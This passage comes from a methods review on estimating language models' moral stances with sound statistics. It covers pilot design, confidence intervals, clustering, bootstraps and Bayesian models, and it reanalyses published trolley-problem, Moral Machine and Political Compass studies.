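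The quantity that leveled off was also a standard deviation between questions. Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of a standard deviation but doesn't shrink it, so one would expect a flat curve. The standard error of an average, however, keeps falling, and going from 16 questions to 64 would halve it. Omar and colleagues warn that detecting rare failures may require larger samples. If one wording in twenty reverses a model's verdict, a random set of 16 wordings has a 44% chance of including no such wording.

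Some researchers test many prompts so that they can choose one for the main study. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, found that this choice is unreliable even with an answer key. They ranked 20 prompts on five random subsets of two tests. With 200 questions per subset, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five subsets. A moral study has no accuracy score for picking the best wording, and the wording closest to the average in a pilot would be there partly by luck.

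### Running a pilot

The following procedure uses the costs and components of Dana's dilemma as an example.

1. Define the target. Write down which wordings count as the same dilemma, which temperature applies, whether the study will report single dilemmas or an average, and the standard error it needs. The example aims for 0.05 on one dilemma.
2. Collect about 20 wordings of the dilemma from more than one writer or model, have people check them, and record what each checked wording cost. In the example it cost as much as 100 draws.
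3. Take four draws of each wording in each order, or 160 draws in all. Send the requests in random order, turn off any caching, and log the response identifiers.
4. Estimate the wording and draw variances. With components like those in the example, the wording variance would have a standard error of about 0.019, which is better than the 0.027 from the original 400 draws but still large. A pilot on ten similar dilemmas, with the estimates averaged, would bring this down to about 0.006.
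5. Calculate the best *n* from the cost rule, round it to an even number, and solve the error formula for *K*. The example gives 26 draws for each of 16 wordings. Repeat the calculation with half and twice the estimated wording variance. Here that gives 36 draws for each of 9 wordings, or 18 draws for each of 30.
6. Start with the middle plan, bringing the pilot's wordings up to the same number of draws. The example already has 20 wordings, more than the 16 it needs, so it should keep them all. Then estimate the components again from the full data, and if the standard error is still above the target, buy more wordings before more draws.

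## Building confidence intervals for a moral stance

A researcher who estimates a model's moral stance has to report how far the estimate may be from the true stance. A 95% confidence interval gives this range as the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The right standard error depends on what the researcher is claiming, and the same verdicts can give intervals whose widths differ by a factor of six.

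### Three intervals from 400 verdicts

The worked example on Dana's dilemma used four wordings with 100 draws each, half in each option order. The wordings had average rates of 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.50, and the stance was 0.60.

| What the interval allows for | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from the same four wordings | 0.023 | 1.96 | 0.60 ± 0.044 |
| 400 verdicts, treated as independent | 0.024 | 1.96 | 0.60 ± 0.048 |
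| New wordings as well as new draws | 0.091 | 3.18 | 0.60 ± 0.29 |

The ±0.044 interval uses only the draw variance, 0.205 divided by 400. It is correct for a claim about these four wordings in these two orders.

The naive interval of ±0.048 ignores the wordings and uses a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 0.24/400. It is slightly too wide for a claim about these four wordings, because it counts fixed differences between the cells as sampling error. For a claim about wordings in general, it is much too narrow, because it treats the 400 observations as independent when the study has only four wordings.

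The interval of ±0.29 is calculated from the four wording averages. Their standard deviation is 0.183, and dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 0.091. Multiplying this by 3.18, the value from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives the interval. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from only four numbers is imprecise and often too low.

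The researcher can conclude that the model leans towards "permissible" under these four wordings, where the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.64, but not that it leans either way under wordings in general, where the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.89 and includes an even split. If the researcher had spread the same 400 draws over 20 wordings, the standard error would have been about 0.046 and the multiplier 2.09. The interval would then have been ±0.095, with a lower end of 0.505, just high enough to exclude an even split.

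Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They separate benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, includes results for 22 models. The usual formula gave intervals much too wide for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The excess width is small in Dana's case only because draws vary much more than wordings do.

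### Why more draws make the naive interval worse

Suppose many researchers each pick four new wordings of Dana's dilemma and compute the naive interval. With the variance components from the example and roughly bell-shaped wording effects, the intervals would contain the general stance this often:

| Draws in each study | Naive interval | Studies whose interval contains the general stance |
|---|---|---|
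| 40 | ±0.15 | 82% |
| 400 | ±0.05 | 40% |
| 4,000 | ±0.015 | 14% |

More draws narrow the interval around the average of the four wordings used, but that average still typically differs from the general stance by about 0.09. In Messing's study, coverage fell to 78% with 2,000 matches for the same reason.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how naive confidence intervals can fail, using real answers to GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When Qiu reduced the number of templates from 100 to 10 but kept the number of problems at 100, the standard deviation of a model's score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The naive intervals stayed about as wide, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

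### Wording averages and clustered standard errors

The simplest valid method for wordings in general takes four steps:

1. Calculate the verdict rate in each cell.
2. Average the two option orders, so that each wording has one number.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these numbers by the square root of the number of wordings.
4. Multiply by the *t* value for one degree of freedom fewer than the number of wordings.

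The spread of the wording averages already includes the noise from the draws, so the draw variance needs no separate estimate.

Clustered standard errors reach nearly the same result from the individual verdicts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The formula is

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum of products

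The adjustment for clustering multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for each pair of verdicts in the same cluster, then sums the products, counting each pair twice. If verdicts under the same wording tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel when the verdicts are unrelated, leaving the ordinary standard error nearly unchanged.

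On real benchmark results, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on DROP but only 1.10 on RACE-H, both reading tests. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, the closest case to rewording, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

With few clusters, the formula makes the interval too narrow. For Dana's four wordings, the clustered standard error is 0.079, and multiplying by 1.96 gives ±0.155, about half the width of the *t* interval. This happens because the formula in effect divides by the number of clusters instead of one fewer, and because 1.96 ignores the uncertainty in the spread. Multiplying 0.079 by the square root of 4/3 and using 3.18 in place of 1.96 corrects both problems and gives ±0.29 again. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, applies a *t* adjustment of this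 kind. Its 6,684 pairs of scenarios come from only 115 templates, and some of the illusions have few templates.

The researcher also has to choose the right clusters. For a claim about many dilemmas, each cluster is a whole dilemma with all its wordings and draws, which is why Huang resampled by dilemma. But this misses any error the dilemmas share, such as the effect of a common closing question, because a shared error adds nothing to the spread between clusters.

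Wordings can also be less independent than they look. Twenty paraphrases might be five light edits of each of four texts, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. One solution is to group them by writer or original text. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray infer the groups from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and estimate performance with a model that accounts for the grouping. This reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. Text similarity is only a rough guide for grouping moral wordings, though, because replacing "promised" with "agreed" barely changes the text but may change the verdict.

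### Resampling wordings, then draws

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the data as a stand-in for the population and sampling from it repeatedly. For Dana's dilemma, a computer picks four wordings at random from the four in the study, allowing repeats. For each pick, it samples 50 verdicts from each option order, again allowing repeats. It averages the results, repeats the procedure thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the averages.

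A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the wordings and then the verdicts within each wording. A cluster bootstrap resamples the wordings but keeps each wording's verdicts as they are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes both and notes that the hierarchical version is more conservative. In the example they hardly differ. The hierarchical bootstrap gives about 0.44 to 0.76, and the cluster bootstrap gives about 0.45 to 0.75. Resampling only the verdicts would give 0.56 to 0.64, but that interval applies only to the four wordings in the example. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that in tests of software agents, resampling only repeated runs similarly leaves out the variation between scenarios.

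Both bootstrap intervals for Dana are much narrower than the *t* interval, because no resample can contain a wording outside the original four. In Qiu's data, a nominal 95% cluster bootstrap had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, coverage was 53% with tasks from two repositories and 0% with tasks from one. A moral study with one wording has the same problem as the one-repository test, since it has no other wording to resample.

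*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods on simulated and real benchmark data and advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items. Most versions of the bootstrap produced intervals that were too narrow. One smoothed version kept its nominal coverage on ratings, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew. Few moral studies have 100 wordings of a dilemma, so the *t* interval is usually the better choice.

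The spread can also be estimated from data outside the study. Qiu used a pilot on other questions to estimate how similar problems from the same template are, then widened the naive intervals accordingly. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores, even with 10 templates. A moral study could pool the wording variance from ten similar dilemmas with four wordings each. That gives 30 degrees of freedom instead of three, so the multiplier falls to 2.04 and the interval for Dana narrows from ±0.29 to about ±0.19. This assumes that Dana's dilemma is about as sensitive to wording as the others. Dilemmas on which the model always gives the same verdict would be a bad source, because their wording variance is close to zero.

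### Mixed and Bayesian logistic models

A mixed logistic model describes the chance of each verdict:

log-odds of "permissible" = intercept + order effect + wording effect

A mixed-effects model treats wording as a random effect. With several dilemmas, it can include an effect for each dilemma and another for each closing question that dilemmas share. Clustering by dilemma can't account for both.

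A Bayesian version adds *priors*, which specify how plausible different values of each unknown are before the data come in. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, and recommends them for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The main benefit is *partial pooling*, in which the model pulls each dilemma's estimated rate towards the average of the others, and pulls harder when the dilemma has fewer draws.

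*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with naive intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. In an agent benchmark, the estimated effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the Bayesian model than under a cluster bootstrap. Some of this stability is built in, because partial pooling keeps estimates from moving far. Pooling helps when the dilemmas are alike, but it can hide one that differs from the rest.

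Mixed models can fail badly when there are few wordings. The estimated wording variance is zero whenever the wording averages differ no more than expected from random variation between draws. With ten draws from each of four wordings, this would happen in about one study in four, even though the true standard deviation between wordings in the example is 18 percentage points. The fitted model then treats all the wordings as equivalent and produces roughly the naive interval. Researchers who get an estimate of zero should therefore check the *t* interval on the wording averages, which doesn't rely on that estimate.

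A researcher who fits a Bayesian model to only four wordings should try two or three reasonable priors for the wording variance and report how much the interval changes. If it changes a lot, the study needs more wordings.

To estimate the stance, the researcher should add each possible wording effect to the intercept, convert each sum to a rate, and average the rates. Converting the intercept alone doesn't give the stance, for the same reason that averaging the cells in logits didn't. If the typical wording has a rate of 0.80 and the wording effects have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the average rate is 0.70.

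### Rates near 0 and 1

If a model answers "permissible" in all ten draws from one cell, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed rate. It includes every candidate for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, so for ten out of ten it runs from 0.72 to 1.00. The *exact interval* (Clopper–Pearson) uses the binomial probabilities directly and runs from 0.69 to 1.00.

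Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. The usual 95% interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to their nominal coverage at every size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

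The Wilson and exact intervals both assume independent verdicts, so neither accounts for variation caused by wording. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in clusters, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage throughout; these intervals and ordinary clustered standard errors did not. The test favored the Bayesian model, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same distributions that the model used as priors. In further simulations with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the truth at least as often as the usual ones.

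The *t* interval on wording averages is also unreliable when the averages are near 0 or 1. If the averages are 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.70, it runs from 0.69 to 1.15, although an average cannot exceed 1. If all four are 1.00, its width is zero. The researcher can then count the wordings that produce a majority for "permissible" instead. Four out of four give an exact interval from 0.40 to 1.00 for the share of all wordings with that majority, and twenty out of twenty raise the lower end to 0.83. For bootstraps, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding an invented cluster to the data before resampling. This would give unanimous wordings an interval with nonzero width, but the width would depend partly on the invented data.

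### Nine paraphrase pairs out of ten

One study of reasoning modes has both a small sample and extreme rates. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Twenty of the scenarios formed ten pairs, each presenting one case in two wordings. In both modes, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Madur had hypothesized that rewording would flip a non-trivial share of verdicts, and marked that hypothesis "rejected".

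The data are too few for that conclusion. The exact interval for nine out of ten runs from 0.56 to 1.00, so rewording might flip as many as 44% of such pairs. For ten out of ten, the lower end is 0.69. Madur acknowledges that the intervals are wide and puts them at roughly ±0.20. For nine out of ten, that would give a range from 0.70 to 1.10, which exceeds the maximum possible value of 1.00 and leaves out the values between 0.56 and 0.70.

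Pooling the models doesn't solve the problem, because every model was tested on the same ten pairs in both modes. Across the five models and two modes, 94 of 100 comparisons matched, which would give a Wilson interval of 0.88 to 0.97 if the comparisons were independent. But the ten pairs may be unusually easy, and testing more models on them gives no evidence about other pairs. On 79 of the 100 scenarios, all five models reached the same majority verdict without reasoning, which suggests that many of the cases were not close.

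The data do support the narrower claim that these models rarely changed their verdicts on these ten pairs. To show that at least 90% of similar pairs would get matching verdicts, a study would need 36 pairs with no changed verdicts.

The study handles clustering well elsewhere. Its analysis of 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed included three versions of one case, so Madur repeated the analysis with those versions grouped together. The 95% interval for the change in agreement under reasoning barely moved, from [−0.06, 0.36] to [−0.05, 0.37].

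But resampling can't correct for how those 21 scenarios were chosen. They were the ones with the least agreement when reasoning was off, and items chosen for a low score tend to score higher when measured again, even if nothing has changed. Individual models' verdicts were fairly repeatable, so this effect may be small. Sampling a fresh set of answers without reasoning would show how large it is.

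### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the researcher should give both the same prompts and analyze the difference between their verdicts for each wording. Suppose another model also judges Dana's dilemma, with 100 draws per wording.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
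| Mean | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models answered the same four wordings, so the researcher can compare them wording by wording. The four differences have a standard deviation of only 0.073, so the paired *t* interval is 0.20 ± 0.12, which excludes zero. Wordings that make one model more lenient mostly do the same to the other, and subtracting cancels this shared effect. If the models had answered different sets of wordings, the interval would be 0.20 ± 0.33, and the researcher couldn't tell which model is more lenient.

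Wang calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Once the comparison is paired, sampling noise is usually larger than the remaining variation between questions.

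The same is true for Dana. Sampling noise alone would give the four differences a variance of about 0.004, which is most of the observed 0.0053. More draws would therefore make the comparison more precise, though they would hardly improve the estimate of either stance. Wang's results all come from tests with correct answers, so a moral study should check the balance between sampling noise and other variance in its own data. If a wording makes one model more lenient and the other stricter, pairing can widen the interval.

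Separate intervals for two models are a poor guide to the difference between the models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises declaring a difference only when the two intervals don't overlap. Model A's interval runs from 0.31 to 0.89 and model B's from 0.08 to 0.72. These overlap, so that rule would miss a difference that the paired analysis detects.

When each model gives only one yes/no verdict per item, the differences can only be −1, 0 or 1, and small samples again need a special method. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired verdicts. In Arawjo's later simulations, the older Bonett–Price interval, which adjusts the counts slightly before applying the usual formula, had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster.

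### Refusals as a third outcome

Some answers contain no verdict, and how a researcher handles them can change the measured stance by more than the width of the interval. Suppose 100 draws from one cell give 60 "permissible", 20 "not permissible" and 20 refusals. The rate of "permissible" is 0.60 among all answers but 0.75 among answers with a verdict. The first rate describes what users will see, while the second describes how the model judges the case when it gives a verdict.

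Reporting all three rates makes both figures available. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for outcomes with several categories. It uses a *Dirichlet* prior, which extends the prior for one rate to a set of rates that add up to 1. With a uniform prior, the researcher adds 1 to each count, which gives 61, 21 and 21 here. The 95% intervals are then about 0.50 to 0.68 for "permissible" and 0.13 to 0.29 for refusals. *Don't Pass@k* uses the same approach and lets the researcher assign a score to each category. Like the Wilson interval, these intervals apply only to draws from one cell. For wordings in general, the researcher can calculate the refusal rate for each wording and use a *t* interval on those rates.

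Dropping refusals and pooling the remaining verdicts also gives less weight to wordings that draw more refusals. Suppose the model in the worked example refused half the time under wordings 1 and 2, but its remaining verdicts split as before. Those two wordings would supply 50 verdicts each and the other two 100 each, so the pooled rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.55. Averaging the separate rates for the four wordings keeps their weights equal.

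Technical failures need separate treatment because a server error is not evidence about the model's stance. Madur excluded the 37 of 3,000 calls that failed or returned malformed output, which were too few to affect the overall results much. Researchers with more missing answers should count errors and refusals separately for each wording and resend the failed requests.

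## How single-prompt studies have misstated model stances

A study that gives a model only one wording of each dilemma can report a narrow interval around the wrong number. In the worked example, the model's stance was 0.60, but the rate was 0.80 for Dana's first wording and 0.40 for the third. A researcher who used only the first wording would overstate how strongly the model leans towards "permissible", and one who used only the third would wrongly report that it leans towards "not permissible".

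A single prompt can also produce a *false difference between models* when it shifts one model's verdicts much more than another's. And if the prompt makes a model decline to answer, a researcher may *read the refusal as a moral view*, for example by counting every answer other than "permissible" as disapproval. Published studies contain all four errors.

### A utilitarian turn

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked whether models that reason better are more willing to harm one person to save several. They used two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

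Pfeffer and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, with a trolley prompt that began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. Over 1,000 requests, GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. On the footbridge dilemma, the rates were 0% and 40.1%. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had become decisively more utilitarian, though they acknowledged that they hadn't varied the prompts. Two of them, Krügel and Uhl, had reason to doubt that one wording was enough. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, from 2023, they and a colleague had asked in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person for five, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for it and sometimes against.

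Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four models and then tried three other prompts. One gave the answer options as "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one described the case instead of naming it, and one asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of yes answers out of 100 per cell. The o3 models, unlike the GPT-4o models, reason before answering.

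| Dilemma and model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
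| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

On the trolley problem, the original prompt produced the wrong rate of yes answers for GPT-4o and a false difference between models. Himmelreich couldn't give o1-mini the new prompts because OpenAI has retired it, but the objection doesn't depend on those results, because if GPT-4o says yes 99% or 100% of the time, no other model can be more than one percentage point above it. GPT-4o's average over the four prompts is 57%, which is far from its rate under any of them, so the separate rates are more informative.

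The footbridge result partly holds. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing in 71% and 43% of answers, and the other two never did. That is a wider gap than Himmelreich found with the original prompt. But when the question was about permissibility, GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing most often.

Rerunning the original prompt on the same dated version of GPT-4o gave different results. The model answered yes 41.5% of the time in Pfeffer and colleagues' 2025 study, 30.3% on March 5, 2026, and 14% on March 14. The 2025 study's 1,000 requests give a margin of error of about three percentage points, and both later results fall far outside it. Sampling alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two March runs less than one time in a thousand. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, but didn't record the identifier that OpenAI returns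 for its server configuration, so this remains a guess.

### What the refusals hid

In the March 14 run with the original trolley prompt, 69% of GPT-4o's replies contained no clear answer. In some, the model refused outright, and in others it discussed how hard the problem was. Comparing yes rates between models counts all these replies as less utilitarian than a yes. Himmelreich argues that these replies are reactions to the prompt and mask a utilitarian disposition.

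The clear answers in the same run, 14 yeses and 17 noes, support only half of that. If the prompt had only made GPT-4o evade, and the model would otherwise have said yes 99% of the time, nearly all the clear answers should have been yeses, unless it evaded mostly when it would have said yes. So the prompt probably changed some verdicts as well as suppressing others.

Excluding refusals can still misstate a model's stance. Pfeffer and colleagues left outright refusals out of their graph, which raised o1-mini's footbridge rate from 40% to 60%. Himmelreich's results show that it is unsafe to guess what a refusing model would have said, because refusals can give way mostly to noes or mostly to yeses. When "No" came first in the footbridge prompt, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28%, and its noes rose from 40% to 66%. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini's refusals fell from 86% to zero,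 and its yeses rose from 2% to 71%.

### Is "Should I?" the same question as "Is it permissible?"

A person can think an act is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it. Changing "Should I pull the lever?" to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" may therefore raise the share of yes answers without the model being inconsistent. By the test used earlier for paraphrases, these are different questions.

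This can't explain GPT-4o's jump on the trolley problem, because the prompt that described the case still asked "Should I?" and GPT-4o answered yes 100% of the time. That result also counts against part of Himmelreich's explanation, that the request for advice caused the evasions. GPT-4o evaded when the prompt asked for advice and named the dilemma without describing it.

A change of meaning is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o-mini's answers on the footbridge, where only the word "permissible" changed the rate, from 7% to 92%. But this model's answers are hard to trust, because on the trolley problem it answered yes to every variant, including an extra one in which Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its 100% on the original trolley prompt is therefore weak evidence for Himmelreich's claim that a model without reasoning can be just as utilitarian.

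Himmelreich varied the opening and the question separately, so no prompt both described the case and asked about permissibility. Testing a prompt that did both would show whether the two changes interact, and whether o3's 43% with a description and 9% with "permissible" come from the facts supplied or from the question.

The word "permissible" also weakens the case for the label "utilitarian". Utilitarians generally hold that one *must* save the five, while many of their opponents think diverting the trolley is allowed. A model that calls it permissible 99% of the time could agree with either side. The footbridge case separates the two views better, and GPT-4o never said yes to it.

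### The Moral Machine and the pull of a label

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned it into text and gave up to 50,000 random scenarios to each of four models from 2023. Every prompt used the same instructions and asked for "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto calculated how much each of nine attributes, such as age or being a pedestrian, changed a group's chance of being spared. Most of the models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do.

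Oh and Demberg reproduced the original study's results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 almost exactly. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Almost all of its nine preferences reversed, including its preference for saving more people.

A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences. When Oh and Demberg investigated why this one did, they found that the program that generated the scenarios had not balanced the attributes between the two cases. Where the groups differed in size, for instance, choosing Case 1 favored the larger group about 75% of the time. A model could therefore appear to have a preference without reading the scenarios. If it always chose Case 1, it would spare the larger group in 75% of these scenarios and the smaller group in 25%, which gives a score of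 +0.50 for saving more lives. If it always chose Case 2, it would score −0.50.

Label bias explains the reversal better than it explains the original result. With the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers. If it had ignored the content and chosen labels at that rate, its apparent preference would have been about 0.03. Larger preferences must have come from the content or from a label bias that was stronger in some kinds of scenario than in others.

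The same flaw may have affected Takemoto's results for PaLM 2, the model furthest from human preferences. It tended to spare smaller groups, people of lower status, women, less fit people, and humans over pets. In the unbalanced scenarios, each of these was on the Case 2 side about three times out of four, so a model biased towards answering "Case 2" would show all of these preferences. PaLM 2's justifications also cited fewer deaths, even when the groups were the same size or the choice killed more people. This is only a suspicion, and checking it would require knowing how often PaLM 2 chose each label.

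When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some preferences vanished. Two versions of the open model OLMo scored close to zero on many attributes, and one of them chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still had clear preferences, but many differed substantially from those in the 2024 study. The models showed no clear preference on fitness or on whether the car should swerve.

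Oh and Demberg then made seven small changes to the prompt, such as adding separators or swapping the labels, and tested them on scenarios that varied one attribute at a time. For each change they compared three answers: the original, the changed prompt with "Case" labels, and the changed prompt with letters. They counted a flip whenever the three weren't identical. Llama 3.1 70B flipped in 16% of the scenarios that set humans against pets and 22% of those that set more lives against fewer, but in 59% of those that varied age and 70% of those that varied gender. Random guessing would give 75%, because three coin tosses all match only a quarter of the time. So the model had fairly robust preferences about humans versus pets and the number of lives, and hardly any preference about gender.

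Even the 16% overstates the effect of wording on that preference. That average includes a format that printed "Case 2" above "Case 1" and had a 54% flip rate. Without that format, the average is about 10%. Some of those flips are sampling noise, since the temperature was 0.6, but the comparison has no repeats of an unchanged prompt to measure how many.

Oh and Demberg tested the small prompt changes only on open-weight models, so they didn't show how GPT-4's preferences respond to rewording. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the worst failures came from a model with 7 billion parameters. But the design flaw matters beyond these models, because any model with a label bias will produce false preferences in unbalanced scenarios.

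*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the first study to 52 models, using the same single prompt. It ranked the models by distance from human preferences and found that larger open models came closer (a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). The smallest Llama models appeared to prefer pets to humans and men to women, and in the earlier scenarios both pets and men were mostly on the Case 1 side. If the new scenarios had the same imbalance, part of the correlation may be due to larger models being less swayed by the case labels, rather than having moral views closer to people's.

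### Forced choices and open answers

The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions, with no neutral option, and scores their answers on an economic and a social scale. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three checked robustness other than by repeating a prompt.

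Röttger and colleagues removed the forcing instruction and gave the test to ten models. Three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95% said that the model couldn't hold an opinion, 63% argued both sides, and only 6% were plain refusals. A forced answer from these models shows what they do under pressure, and reporting it as their political view wrongly treats the absence of a verdict as a verdict.

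They then compared multiple-choice answers with short opinion pieces by GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, using ten prompts for each format. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in the opinion pieces. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way for either model. This suggests that at least one format biased the answers, towards agreement in multiple choice or towards disagreement in the opinion pieces. The opinion pieces were also more right-wing and more libertarian, but that may only reflect which propositions count as left-wing or authoritarian when a respondent agrees with them.

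Rewording multiple-choice questions also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

The models in that study are now outdated, but the problem persists in later work. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models which of two values they preferred and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". They chose one of these neutral options between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned all of those answers into preferences. Neutral options may also draw models away from a side they would otherwise have chosen, as they do with people. In Huang's free-text condition, by contrast, models rarely hedged. How undecided a model looks therefore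 depends heavily on whether the prompt invites a neutral answer.

Researchers have responded in different ways. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects open answers alongside an agreement scale, because a model's habit of agreeing can inflate its scores on the scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the forced test, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different political questionnaires. It limits its conclusions to positions on that test.

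### How common single prompts are

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 45 (65%) addressed how the presentation of a scenario affects the answer, and 28 (41%) measured consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

The survey doesn't count single-prompt studies directly, but 24 of its 69 papers, about a third, didn't address presentation and probably relied on one form of each question. The true share could be higher, because some of the other 45 dealt with presentation in ways other than varying the question, such as filtering out telltale words. Most of the 69 papers give no measure of how consistent the verdicts were.

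Some newer studies vary one facet and fix another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* ran every pair of situations in both orders but used a single prompt structure and described a full exploration of prompt design as beyond its scope.

### In defense of the single prompt

Many findings survive rewording. Under all four of Himmelreich's prompts, GPT-4o refused to endorse pushing the man and o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever. When Röttger and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, both models they tried this on stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, so a single prompt would have been enough to find the quarter. The models' positions within it still moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

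Verdicts on clear cases are even more stable. Oh and Demberg also gave models a choice between killing people and sparing everyone, and Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, averaged over the prompt variants. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instability is concentrated in borderline cases, and the low flip rates on clinical dilemmas fit this pattern. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model recognizes an obvious wrong can probably use one sensible prompt.

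*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) offers a more general defense. The study added distracting text, irrelevant details and old chat histories to moral cases and, contrary to recent work, reached an optimistic view of the models. It measured stability by how similar the responses were in meaning. That is a reasonable test of whether a model still notices the same moral considerations, but it may miss a reversed verdict, because two answers can both discuss the promise and the sick sister and still disagree about Dana.

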